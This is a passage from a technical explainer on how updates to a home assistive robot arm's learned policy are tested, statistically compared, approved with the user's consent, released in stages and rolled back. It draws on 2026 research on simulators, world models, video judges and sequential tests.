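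| real arm, nobody in reach | weak grips, spills, a camera out of place | anything that depends on a person |
| dummy head | stopping distance, contact force, reaction to a head turn | coughs, slumping, discomfort |
| supervised use | whether Dana can drink comfortably | rare failures |

Before any of these tests, software can check that the candidate policy is compatible with the robot. *Nautilus* (2026) describes automatic checks that compare the camera names, number formats and control mode a policy requires with those the robot provides.

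The recorded-data test feeds stored camera images to the candidate policy and compares its movements with the recorded ones. It can cover thousands of moments overnight. It would catch a candidate whose movements near the user's face have doubled in size because someone recalculated their range. However, if the candidate steers the arm a centimeter lower than in the recording, the next stored image no longer shows what the camera would see, so the test can't show whether the arm would recover or hit the counter.

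### The same scene with one change

In a simulated kitchen, the updated policy's movements affect what it observes next. Splat2Act's success rates in simulation and on the real robot were close enough to make simulated testing worth trying. A simulator can also repeat a scene exactly and change one thing partway through.

In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 pairs of simulated attempts. Both attempts in a pair start from the same state and replay the same actions until the gripper nears its target. Then something changes in one of them; for instance, the target moves, the camera shifts or an obstacle appears. The change lowered the success rates of all 14 policies tested, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. π0.5 dropped from 79.7% to 65.7%. Part of the loss is probably because the policies execute actions in chunks, and so work from slightly old images, but giving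 them new images more often didn't close the gap at any setting the researchers tried.

For Dana's arm, the engineer could replay the same approach in two simulations until the straw is 20 centimeters from the simulated face, then turn the head in only one of them. If the arm doesn't stop in either simulation, it has not responded to the turn.

Simulated success rates still need correcting. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behavior, describes SureSim, a method that corrects them using a few real trials. Suppose the candidate policy succeeds in 90% of 500 simulated attempts. The engineer repeats 20 of those scenes on the real arm, and the policy succeeds in 15 of them, compared with 18 in simulation. The real success rate on these scenes is 15 percentage points lower, so the overall estimate drops from 90% to 75%.

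Having only 20 pairs limits the correction's precision, and a retrained policy would need a new correction. The correction also reduces the number of real trials needed only if simulated and real outcomes tend to agree. Peng and colleagues found almost no agreement for broken safety rules, so simulated attempts would add almost no information about those.

### Tests inside a learned world model

An updated policy can be tested in a learned world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the arm's movement. The policy acts on the predicted images and the network predicts what follows, so nobody has to build a simulated scene. According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), such a test should preserve the policies' real-world ranking, success rates and risks.

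Success rates predicted by a world model can correlate closely with real ones. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the correlation was 0.98 across six policies, but the world model received each policy's sequence of movements in advance, so the policies never had to react to its images. *PlayWorld* (2026) let policies react and reports a correlation of 0.88.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five policies on 20 two-arm tasks in a conventional simulator and in seven world models. The best world model's success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, and the correlations for the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Two runs of the simulator had a correlation of 0.94 with each other, so chance explains little of the world models' disagreement with it.

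They then picked 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model underestimated the difference. Turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two of the seven world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. In Dana's kitchen, a world-model test might not reveal that a candidate policy fails when the cup stands a little to the left.

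World models can overestimate or underestimate how well a policy performs. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that other world models showed tasks as complete after failed grasps, and both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. But *PrimeSim* (2026) tested one that underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight policies correctly, but their success rates were widely spread, from 29% to 85%. The robot's current policy and its update may be only a few points apart, which makes them much harder to rank. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), generating the images in fewer steps caused some models to reverse the real order of two policies.

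Few of these tests deal with touch, which matters when the arm is holding a straw to someone's lips. *Physical Canvas* (2026) predicts touch as well as images, and its best version had a correlation of 0.89 with real success on four tasks. For now, a world model is better for finding possible failures to check on the real arm than for approving an updated policy.

### The real arm and a dummy head

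The next trials should use Dana's own arm, because robots with the same model name can differ. *Physical AI* (2026) lists camera placement, fingertip wear and controller settings among the differences. While Dana is in another room, an aide can set out the cup and the tumbler, and the arm can go through its old tasks as well as the new one. Trials of the current and updated policies should start from the same positions and be mixed in random order, so that changing sunlight doesn't favor either policy.

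*RoboLineage* (2026) logs whether each trial succeeded, where it failed, any safety problem, and anything the candidate policy did worse than its parent.

Dana's engineer could next test the policy on a mannequin's head mounted on the wheelchair's headrest, with a force sensor behind the lips and a motor in the neck. Römer and colleagues used a printed face for this step. The motor could turn the head at the same moment in 20 approaches, which nobody could ask Dana to do. The engineer would fill the cup with cold water so that any tilting shows, and record the straw's closest distance, its speed and any force. But a mannequin doesn't cough, slide to the right by mid-afternoon or dislike the angle of the straw, and there is little evidence on how well results with a dummy predict results with a person.

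### Who counts the successes

Watching several hundred attempts takes hours, so researchers increasingly use a vision-language model to judge from video whether each one succeeded. Wan and colleagues conclude that judgments usually reveal less about the task when they take fewer resources, come earlier and are made more often. When an engineer uses judgments to rank policies, an error can lead the engineer to release the wrong version.

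*FailBench* (2026) tested automated judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The judges were reliable when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but close to guessing when success depended on physical contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. The five specialized judges that could be compared directly with the general models they came from all did worse than those models.

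A judge can be much more accurate on attempts similar to those it was trained on. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that its judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new attempts by the type of robot in its training data. On attempts from other laboratories and robots, the judge was slightly worse at separating successes from failures than the model it was trained from.

Instructing the judge to be stricter can make it reject successful attempts too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a judge that accepted 26.1% of failed attempts at one task. A stricter instruction reduced that to 0%, but the judge then recognized only 68.8% of the successes.

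Errors like these also hide differences between versions. If a judge accepts a share t of real successes and a share f of failures, a true success rate p appears as

p_seen = t · p + f · (1 − p)

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.26, an incumbent that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed 91.6% of the time, and a candidate that succeeds 85% of the time appears to succeed 84.7% of the time, so a 10-point drop looks like a 7-point drop. This assumes the judge makes the same errors with both versions, which may not be true. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also notes that as a policy improves, its remaining failures can shift toward those the judge can't detect.

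Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately and measuring them on the same kind of recording the judge will score. One judge they describe was eight points less accurate on videos from a world model than on real ones. For Dana's arm, a video judge could count tumblers that reach the counter. Contact with the dummy's face should be scored using a force sensor and the written safety rules. A person should watch every attempt the judge marks as uncertain and a random sample of those it accepts.

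### How many trials it takes

Suppose the candidate policy brings the straw to the dummy head 30 times without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. The 30 trials therefore rule out failure rates above 9.5% with 95% confidence. At eight drinks a day, a 9.5% failure rate would still mean about five failures a week.

When n is large, n trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. At two minutes each, 3,000 trials take 100 hours. Dana would take more than a year to drink 3,000 times, so even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about three failures a year.

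Comparing two versions takes more trials than most people expect. Suppose the incumbent succeeds 95% of the time (p₁) and the candidate 85% (p₂). The number of trials for each version is

n = [ 1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting errors in either direction, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The result is about 140 trials per version, or more than nine hours of testing for the pair. With the imperfect judge above, it would be about 345 per version.

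These figures also assume independent trials, so, as with Dana's corrections, ten approaches on each of three days, at different hours, are better evidence than thirty in one morning.

Counting successful trials in one home cannot establish that an update causes serious failures less than once in a thousand drinks. The safety filter therefore has to provide most of the protection against rare, dangerous failures, and the trials can check that the filter works. They can also detect large drops in performance, especially if the engineer measures more than success or failure. For example, if the straw used to stop about 5 centimeters from the dummy's lips and now stops at 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0 centimeters, those three trials already suggest that something has changed.

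### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

The 140 trials are for a test whose size the engineer fixes in advance. If one version is much better, that may become clear sooner, but checking an ordinary test after every trial and stopping at a favorable moment produces too many false alarms. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a test called N-SCORE that allows checking after every pair of trials. It keeps a running total of evidence that the candidate is better:

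Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ · [ 1 + ξₙ (r_c − r_i) ], with X₀ = 1

Here r_c and r_i are the candidate's and the incumbent's scores, from 0 to 1, on the nth pair of trials. ξₙ, also between 0 and 1, controls how much that pair can change X, and the software must set it before reading the pair's results. The test ends with the candidate judged better once X reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms, so the threshold is 20 for α = 5%.

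X works like the stake in a bet. If the candidate policy isn't better, X doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

Suppose each attempt with the tumbler earns a quarter of a point for reaching it, gripping it, lifting it and delivering it, and ξ stays at 0.5:

| Pair | Candidate | Incumbent | Multiply by | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
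| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.375 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.29 |

If every later pair had the same result as pair 2, X would pass 20 at pair 13, and the engineer could stop. The real method adjusts ξ as results come in, so X usually passes 20 sooner.

Snyder and colleagues applied the N-SCORE test to existing results from a study that compared pretrained policies with policies trained from scratch. In simulation, a fixed-size test would have used 2,000 trials over five tasks. N-SCORE used 598 with partial credit, 70% fewer, but it used 1,488 when it counted only success or failure. On real robots, it used 286 of 500 trials with partial credit and 388 without. The reduction depends on how large the fixed test was and how different the policies were. On one task in simulation and one on the real robots, N-SCORE reached no decision even with partial credit. After a small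 update, Dana's policy may differ less from the old one than those policies differed from each other, so the test may need more trials.

The 5% limits how often the test would pass a candidate that isn't better. The paper's main theorem instead states it as the chance that a passing candidate isn't better, but that chance also depends on how many of the candidates are better.

### No difference found, or no worse

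Dana only needs the candidate policy to be no worse than the incumbent at opening the refrigerator, but a test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish this. Suppose the incumbent opens the refrigerator in 19 of 20 trials and the candidate in 17. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, yet the results are compatible with the candidate being anywhere from about 8 percentage points better to about 28 worse. With fewer trials, the test is even more likely to find no significant difference.

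A non-inferiority test turns the question around. Before testing, the engineer and Dana agree on a margin δ, the largest drop in success she would accept for that task. The candidate passes only if the results rule out a drop as large as δ. If both versions really succeed at the same rate p, the number of trials for each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

At a success rate of 95%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 75 trials per version, and a margin of 5 points requires about 300.

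N-SCORE tests only whether one policy is better, but its formula can also include a margin. If the engineer adds δ to each difference, a pair in which both versions do equally well counts slightly in the candidate's favor. With δ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.5, each tie multiplies X by 1.05, so X reaches 20 after 62 ties in a row. If the candidate fails where the incumbent succeeds, X is multiplied by 0.55, which cancels about 12 ties. Snyder and colleagues don't report testing this version.

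The margin should depend on the task. Dana might accept a 10-point drop in the success rate for opening the refrigerator if the arm got better at holding her tumbler. For pulling a blanket off her mouth, any margin she would accept is too small to test in one home, which is one more reason to have a frozen older version of the policy handle that request.

### ROBO-COP: testing candidates during ordinary work

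Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, published in October, describe a system called ROBO-COP that tests each candidate on the tasks the robot has to do anyway. A vision-language model, the orchestrator, plans each task and calls either the learned policy or scripted movements. The system then updates the policy as follows:

1. Software cuts every attempt into skills, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and keeps the successful ones as training data, even if the attempt failed later.
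2. A language model decides when training is worthwhile and names up to four target skills. An engineer's usual adapter method then produces a candidate from the original policy.
3. For a window of up to 25 attempts, the orchestrator tries the candidate first on the target skills. If the candidate fails, it falls back on the incumbent or a scripted movement.
4. At the end of the window, the system adopts the candidate or reverts to the incumbent.

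Adoption requires two inequalities to hold:

succ(W) ≥ b − 0.1

r_c(s) ≥ r_inc(s) − 0.1, for every skill s that the system could check

The first check compares the task success rate during the window, succ(W), with the incumbent's recent rate, b. The second compares how often the candidate and the incumbent complete the skills that earlier candidates were adopted for. A language model also reviews the logs to see whether the candidate itself performed the target skills, because the fallback can complete a task after the candidate has failed. The model can reject the update. If the candidate fails repeatedly, the system can revert to the incumbent after five attempts. If fewer than five attempts use the candidate, the system discards the candidate.

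After either decision, the system marks as unverified any old advice against using the policy. Otherwise the orchestrator might keep avoiding a grasp that the new policy has learned.

The researchers compared three systems on ten simulated tasks, allowing 100 attempts at each task for learning and then testing from 50 new starting positions. ROBO-COP succeeded in 73.8% of the final attempts. A system that trained every 30 attempts and used every new version without checking it succeeded in 65.8%, and one that never changed its policy succeeded in 64.8%.

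### What the adoption decisions show

ROBO-COP never trained on three of the ten tasks. On the other seven, it produced 12 candidate policies and rejected five. The first candidate failed on four tasks, and the second passed on three of those. The unchecked system did worse than the fixed policy on several of these tasks, either during learning or in the final test, which supports the rejections.

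ROBO-COP's average lead over the fixed-policy system is less reliable than it looks. In a block-sorting task, the fixed-policy system had saved bad advice in its memory and succeeded only 6% of the time in the final test, compared with 60% for ROBO-COP. Without that task, the lead shrinks from 9 points to 4. On the four tasks where ROBO-COP ended with the original policy, it still scored 5.5 points higher, although the two systems then differed only in the contents of their memories. Each system had only one learning run per task.

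Adopting an updated policy did not always improve performance. Six tasks ended with an updated policy, and on three of them ROBO-COP did worse in the final test than the system with the fixed policy. For example, it scored 72% against 90% at taking bananas out of a bin. Differences in memory and luck may explain some of this, but the test used to adopt updates may also have contributed. Its two inequalities resemble non-inferiority tests, but they compare observed success rates without allowing for chance. Suppose the current policy succeeds 70% of the time and the candidate's true success rate is 50%. The candidate has a 21% chance of getting the at least 15 successes in 25 attempts that it needs to satisfy the first inequality. With a window of ten attempts, as on the real robot, the chance of satisfying it is 38%.

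The second inequality also has gaps. It doesn't apply to the first candidate, because no earlier one has been adopted. It excludes any skill the candidate used fewer than five times during the window, so a rarely used skill can disappear without blocking adoption. It also sometimes counts a skill as finished when the arm has only stopped moving, which is why the language model's review matters.

The researchers tested ROBO-COP on a real robot with three tasks, using 50 learning attempts and 20 test attempts for each. On one task, ROBO-COP adopted an updated policy and succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 35% for the fixed policy. On another, it rejected the update and stayed at 40%, the same as the fixed policy. It never trained on the third task. Average success across the three tasks was 50.0%, compared with 38.3% for the fixed policy. When the researchers forced an update on the third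 task and used it without testing it first, success was 20% instead of 40%.

On one simulated task, testing took up half of the 100 learning attempts, in two windows of 25. Even so, ROBO-COP succeeded in 73.2% of its learning attempts, compared with 68.7% for the fixed policy. On the real robot, however, a person had to reset the scene after each attempt.

### From sorting blocks to bringing a straw

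Trying a candidate during ordinary work is reasonable for blocks, because the incumbent can pick up any block the candidate drops. But it can't undo a straw in the eye or hot tea on Dana's chest. ROBO-COP also estimates how good a candidate is by letting it fail, and may need five failed attempts before it stops the test early. A margin of 10 points is reasonable when the failures are missed grasps, but not when they are injuries.

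For Dana, live use should therefore come last, after the candidate policy has passed its tests with the dummy head. The first trials could be two drinks of cold water each morning, with the aide's hand on a stop switch and the safety filter on. At that pace, a window of 25 attempts takes almost two weeks. If the arm hesitates or misses under the candidate, it should return to its resting position before the incumbent takes over, because the incumbent's training may not have included starting partway through another policy's approach. When the aide leaves, the arm should switch back to the incumbent for the rest of the day.

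## Deciding who approves an update, and how to release and undo it

Suppose the candidate policy has passed its tests, including two weeks of supervised mornings. The next decision is whether it may bring Dana her drinks while she is alone. Any of several people could decide, or a program (an automated gate) could release any candidate whose results meet fixed limits.

| Approver | Can see | Can judge | Stands to gain or lose |
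|---|---|---|---|
| manufacturer | test results, training data, faults in other homes | whether the tests are good enough | sales, support costs, liability |
| remote operator | live images and logs | whether a movement looks normal | a quieter shift |
| occupational therapist | Dana's posture and head movement, once a month | whether the approach suits her body | professional responsibility |
| aide | the straw and the counter, at close range | spills, slips, contact with Dana's face | time |
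| Dana | every drink | comfort, and whether the change is worth having | her health and independence |
| automated gate | every logged number | whether the numbers meet the limits | nothing, but whoever sets the limits does |

Only the manufacturer would know that the same grasp had failed in another home. But the manufacturer also has a reason to move everyone to the newest version, because supporting one version costs less than supporting many. The therapist can judge an update only by how the arm behaves, because nobody can read a policy's weights the way therapists could read and review Shankar and colleagues' decision trees.

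Automated judgments can help, but a person should confirm them. In *RoboLineage*, a language model drafts a ticket that recommends releasing the candidate, holding it, going back to an earlier version or collecting more data, and an operator decides. The researchers didn't measure how good these recommendations are, but they did test the system on a related decision, which recordings to accept as training data. It agreed with experts on 482 of 500 recordings, but accepted about 4 of the 194 that the experts had rejected. That is accurate enough for sorting data, but not for approving a policy that will move the arm near someone's face.

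### Who approves which change

The more a change can affect, the more people should have to approve it. This is a proposal, since no standard sets out who should approve which changes.

| Change | Who decides | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| a longer pause between sips, within the tested range | Dana | nothing |
| a photograph of a new cup | Dana, with the aide's help | similar cups, and a counter without the cup |
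| a faster approach, within the safety filter's limits | Dana; the therapist looks at it on the next visit | one attempt away from her face |
| a wipe after each drink | Dana and an engineer | every new transition between skills |
| new weights | an engineer, the therapist and Dana | the full series of tests |
| a new limit in the safety filter | the manufacturer, after asking Dana and the therapist | a new risk assessment, separate from any policy update |

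For new weights, the engineer approves the test results, the therapist approves the way the cup reaches Dana, and Dana decides whether she wants the change. Any of the three can block the update. The aide reports what she sees but doesn't vote, because a faster arm would save her time whether or not Dana liked it.

Requiring three approvals can delay a useful repair by weeks, especially if the therapist visits once a month. A video call could shorten the wait. If a skill turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer should be able to switch it off immediately without anyone's agreement. Installing a replacement should still need all three approvals.

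### What Dana has to know, and how she can refuse

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize some updates to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends telling users that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. It also recommends describing each change and the device's current performance, for example in a version history.

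Dana can't leaf through a manual, so the arm could read her a short summary: "The new version held the tumbler in 76 of 80 tests, up from 44. It opened the refrigerator in 75, down from 77. The cup will come from slightly lower. You can go back to the old version at any time." The summary should always include anything that got worse.

If Dana doesn't answer, she keeps the incumbent policy. One "no" is enough to refuse, and she doesn't have to give a reason. Accepting should take two signals, a spoken "yes" and a press of a particular pad while the arm is parked. Suppose the error rates are the same as before, 5% for spoken answers and 20% for presses. If the errors are independent, the system will mistake a refusal for acceptance 1% of the time (0.05 × 0.20), but 24% of real acceptances will fail the first time (1 − 0.95 × 0.80). The arm can ask once more the next day, but after that it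 should stop asking, or she may agree just to end the questions.

Dana also has to be able to refuse when she has slid away from the pads or lost her voice. She can't use a stop switch then, so the arm has to treat silence as a refusal, staying away from her face and putting the cup back. A candidate that no longer waits for her signal, or no longer stops when she turns her head, shouldn't be offered to her for approval.

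Dana may still find it hard to refuse an update for other reasons. If the manufacturer stops supporting the old version after a month, she has to choose between an update she dislikes and no arm. The manufacturer should tell her how long it will support each version. The aide shouldn't decide for her, and the arm shouldn't prompt her for a decision while the aide is waiting to leave.

### Whether Dana may accept more risk

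Suppose Dana understands that a faster arm is more dangerous and wants it anyway. One argument for letting her choose is that other adults drink hot coffee in moving cars without asking permission. Disability advocates use the term "dignity of risk" for the idea that protecting people from every danger also takes away ordinary choices. Refusing her request also carries a risk, because if the arm is too slow or too restricted to be useful, she may drink less while she is alone, and too little fluid can make her ill.

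The main argument against this is that nobody can tell her how large the risk is, because tests in one home can't measure how often rare injuries happen. She would notice the time saved at every drink, but might get no warning before an injury. The arm could also injure other people, such as an aide leaning over the chair. And if an insurer cut her care hours because the arm had become faster, her choice would no longer be entirely free.

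At 3 centimeters a second, the last 30 centimeters take 10 seconds. Doubling the speed would save her 5 seconds a drink, or 40 seconds over eight drinks. It would also quadruple the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram arm and cup, from 0.0009 to 0.0036 joules, which is above the 0.001 joules that Römer and colleagues allowed for a fork near an eye. The time saved doesn't justify the added energy, so the manufacturer has good reason to keep the speed limit fixed.

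The argument from independence is stronger. If Dana must choose between using the arm alone and having no drink until 12:30, she should be able to accept more spills, more failed grasps and some uncertainty about rare faults. The soft straw and the filter's limit near her face would stay in place. She could also choose a higher speed away from her face, provided nobody else is within reach.

### A record of the whole version

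The arm's behavior depends on more than the policy's weights. In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) replayed recorded movements in simulation after replacing the range that converts the policy's output into arm movements. The replacement came from a similar set of tasks, so an engineer could plausibly pick it by mistake. Of 28 recordings that succeeded with the right range, only 2 succeeded with the wrong one, and 11 failed with even the smallest shift toward the wrong range that Tai tried. Because these were replays, with no policy using feedback from the scene to correct the movements, the results don't show how often a real arm would fail.

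Software can detect this error before the arm moves. It takes n stored movements z, in the policy's own numbers, converts them with the old and the new range, and averages the difference:

Γ = (1/n) Σ ‖ U_new(z) − U_old(z) ‖

Here U is the conversion into real movements. If an update isn't supposed to change the range, Γ should be exactly zero.

*RoboLineage* fixes the list of training recordings before training begins. It then links that list to the policy's weights, its parent policy, the version of the training code and the version to return to if something goes wrong. Each file has a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so a later change to the file changes the code. The records take less than a thousandth of the space of the raw recordings.

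The *Physical AI* survey gives an example of a release manifest, a list of everything that has to match, for laboratory robots that are getting a new policy for opening vial caps. The manifest covers the weights, image processing, movement units and scaling, controller settings, motor firmware and supported hardware. It also ties each robot to its own camera, tool and force-sensor calibration, which engineers can't copy from another robot of the same model.

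Dana's record would also need the safety filter's version and limits, her saved settings, the photographs of her cup, the test results and the name of each person who approved the update.

### Releasing the update in stages

In the vial example, a few robots run the new policy under supervision while others keep the old one for comparison. The team sets its criteria beforehand, including contact forces, human interventions and recovery time. It also reviews the results separately for each hardware version.

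Dana has only one arm, so the comparison has to take place on different days:

1. The engineer completes the record and checks that the files on the arm match it.
2. Software stores the incumbent's whole record on the arm, so that going back doesn't depend on an internet connection.
3. The aide and the engineer practice a rollback while Dana is out of reach.
4. For its first 100 drinks, the candidate works on alternate days, at half the usual top speed and with cold drinks only. The frozen older version still handles the blanket.
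5. If nothing has triggered a rollback, the engineer restores the normal limits and reviews the next 25 drinks.
6. The incumbent stays on the arm until the following update has been through the same steps.

At eight drinks a day, step 4 takes 25 days. A hundred drinks without a serious failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, so the tighter limits matter. The earlier tests should include the half-speed setting, since a policy may behave differently when the arm moves more slowly.

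Comparing each candidate only with the previous version can hide a slow decline. If the arm opens the refrigerator 95% of the time and each of six updates lowers that rate by 3 percentage points, every update stays within a 5-point margin, but the success rate ends at 77%. The FDA guidance recommends comparing a changed device with both the last version and the original one. For Dana's arm, the original would be the first version approved in her home.

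### When to go back

The engineer should set the triggers for a rollback before the release, when nobody has an interest yet in explaining a failure away.

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| the straw presses too hard on her face, or the arm breaks another safety rule | stop at once; a person reviews the recording before the arm approaches her again |
| Dana asks for the old version | switch once the cup is back on the counter |
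| the filter brakes far more often than with the incumbent | switch after the current drink |
| four failed deliveries in a block of 25 | switch after the current drink |
| the camera bracket has moved | stop deliveries until someone recalibrates the camera |

The four-failure rule allows for bad luck. If the candidate really fails 5% of the time, a block of 25 drinks has about a 3% chance of triggering a needless rollback. If it fails 20% of the time, the chance of a rollback is about 77%. The last row is different because the old policy would also miss the cup.

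Software should never switch policies while the arm is moving toward Dana's mouth. In the survey's example, each robot keeps hold of what it is carrying and comes to a safe stop. The team then restores the complete earlier configuration, checks the calibration and runs a physical test before the robot goes back to work. Firmware that can't simply be reversed needs a recovery procedure tested in advance. Even a perfect rollback can't undo physical effects such as a spilled sample or a burn.

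If a rollback happens at 10:00, nobody is there to supervise that physical test. The arm could bring the cup to a point well away from Dana's face and check its position with the cameras. If the check fails, she would have to wait until 12:30. A drinking tube clipped to the wheelchair would give her water in the meantime and make it easier to choose a cautious rollback trigger.

### Settings and memory that belong to a version

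A rollback has to restore any settings that changed with the update, as well as the old weights. Suppose the old policy stops the straw 2 centimeters too far left, and a saved correction moves it 2 centimeters right. The new policy aims correctly, so the engineer sets the correction to zero. If a rollback restores only the weights, the straw will stop 2 centimeters too far left.

But resetting everything would erase what Dana has told the arm since the release. The software should therefore separate settings that compensate for a particular policy from facts and preferences that hold under any policy. Position corrections, advice about when to use the policy and the history of its recent attempts are rolled back along with the policy. The photograph of a new cup and a request for longer sips stay, as long as the old version can use them safely.

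Calibration needs its own rule because the saved calibration will be wrong if the aide has moved the camera since the release. The software should keep the newest calibration that passes a check. Each correction from the trial period also needs a label showing which version prompted it. Otherwise, if Dana said "lower" in response to the candidate, that correction could change the incumbent.

### The law in late 2026

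In the United States, FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to AI devices reviewed before sale through the 510(k), De Novo or PMA process. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their effects, and can then release them without a new application for each. Under the 2024 edition, the manufacturer should also state whether changes happen automatically and whether they differ between patients. In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery requires an outside body to assess machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to a European Parliament summary. A learned safety filter that keeps changing could therefore need such an assessment, while a filter with fixed rules probably wouldn't. Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery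 Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) says the requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, but manufacturers should check this date against the consolidated text of 29 May 2026 in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Under the EU's AI Act, a later change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment, if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. Changes that the provider fixed and documented in advance don't count. Which of these rules cover a particular arm depends on how the manufacturer describes its purpose and how regulators classify it.

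### A different policy in every home

No accepted practice exists for approving a policy that differs in every home. The 2024 FDA guidance allows local changes but recommends a limited number of specific ones that the manufacturer can verify. A manufacturer can specify a range of approach speeds in advance, but it is much harder to specify the weights that will result from training on a tumbler Dana hasn't bought yet.

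Staged release doesn't solve this either. In the vial example, problems show up on a few robots before the rest get the same policy. If Dana's weights exist only on her arm, no other robot can try them first. *RoboLineage* could keep track of her versions, but it hasn't been tested on a fleet of robots in different places.

Full testing in every home would take too long. Comparing two versions on one task with a 5-point margin takes about 300 trials of each version, or 20 hours in total at two minutes a trial. For 1,000 homes, that would be 20,000 hours for a single task.

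A regulator could instead approve the procedure that produces the policies, with the same base policy, data checks, tests and safety filter used in every home. The manufacturer would then have to show how often the procedure produces a bad policy, by thoroughly testing those policies in a sample of homes. There is no agreed size for this sample, or way to make sure it includes enough people with Dana's injury, a narrow kitchen or an unreliable voice.

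## Letting the robot practice by trial and error in an occupied home

Every update so far has relied on something a person showed, said or pressed. Dana's robot arm could also learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, by gripping the tumbler in slightly different ways and repeating what works. This can fix faults that no demonstration covers, but the arm has to fail sometimes to learn, and Dana can't pick up what it drops.

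### What practice adds, and what it needs

A policy that only imitates can at best be as good as its demonstrations, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues point out in *π*0.6* (2026). If the operator fumbled with the tumbler, the policy learns to fumble. Reinforcement learning looks instead for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t. An engineer might give a point for each tumbler lifted cleanly, or subtract a point for every step the task takes. The arm can then become faster and more reliable than the person who taught it, partly because it practices on the mistakes it actually makes.

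To learn by trial and error, the arm has to vary its attempts. If it always grips the tumbler halfway up, it can't discover that a lower grip holds better. After each attempt, it also needs a success signal and a reset, which here means putting the tumbler back on the counter before the next attempt.

In a laboratory, a researcher can judge the robot's attempts and put the objects back. At home, Dana can judge them, but not two hundred a day. When the task is lifting a tumbler, a force sensor in the robot's wrist could replace her by checking that the arm holds the tumbler's weight for five seconds. A model that judges from video would be a poor substitute, because the ones tested in *FailBench* performed close to chance when success depended on contact.

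Resets are harder to arrange. The aide could put the tumbler back, but she spends the early morning getting Dana out of bed. After 9:30, if the tumbler falls on the floor, practice stops until 12:30. If each attempt has a 10% chance of knocking the tumbler out of the arm's reach, a session lasts ten attempts on average. Using an empty plastic tumbler on a tray with a raised rim would make sessions longer. The arm could also practice putting the tumbler back down at the end of each attempt, so that every success sets up the next attempt.

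Stopping an attempt can leave the scene unsafe. In the position paper *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note that canceling a task doesn't undo its physical effects, so a robot that gives up while holding a full container still has to put it down. A practice program that only stops the arm after 30 seconds could leave it holding a cup of water over Dana's lap.

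### RECAP: practice for a large policy

The best-known recent example of this kind of learning on real robots is RECAP, from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5. Amin and colleagues describe it as a cycle:

1. Engineers train a policy and a value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
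3. The robot attempts the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert can take over by remote control to demonstrate a correction.
4. Engineers retrain the value function on all the data so far.
5. They retrain the policy with its help and return to step 3.

The value function V estimates from the camera images and the instruction how long the robot still needs to finish. Software uses it to calculate the advantage of each stretch of movement, which is how much better things went than expected:

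A(oₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

For example, suppose the arm loses 1 point per step and is expected to need 100 more steps to deliver the cup, so V is −100. If it needs 30 more after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20. If the gripper fumbles and the arm needs 80 more after those 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 80 + 100 = −30.

The software then adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the number is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy trains on both good and bad movements with these labels, and when the robot is in use, the software supplies the "positive" label. This lets the policy learn from failed attempts without copying them.

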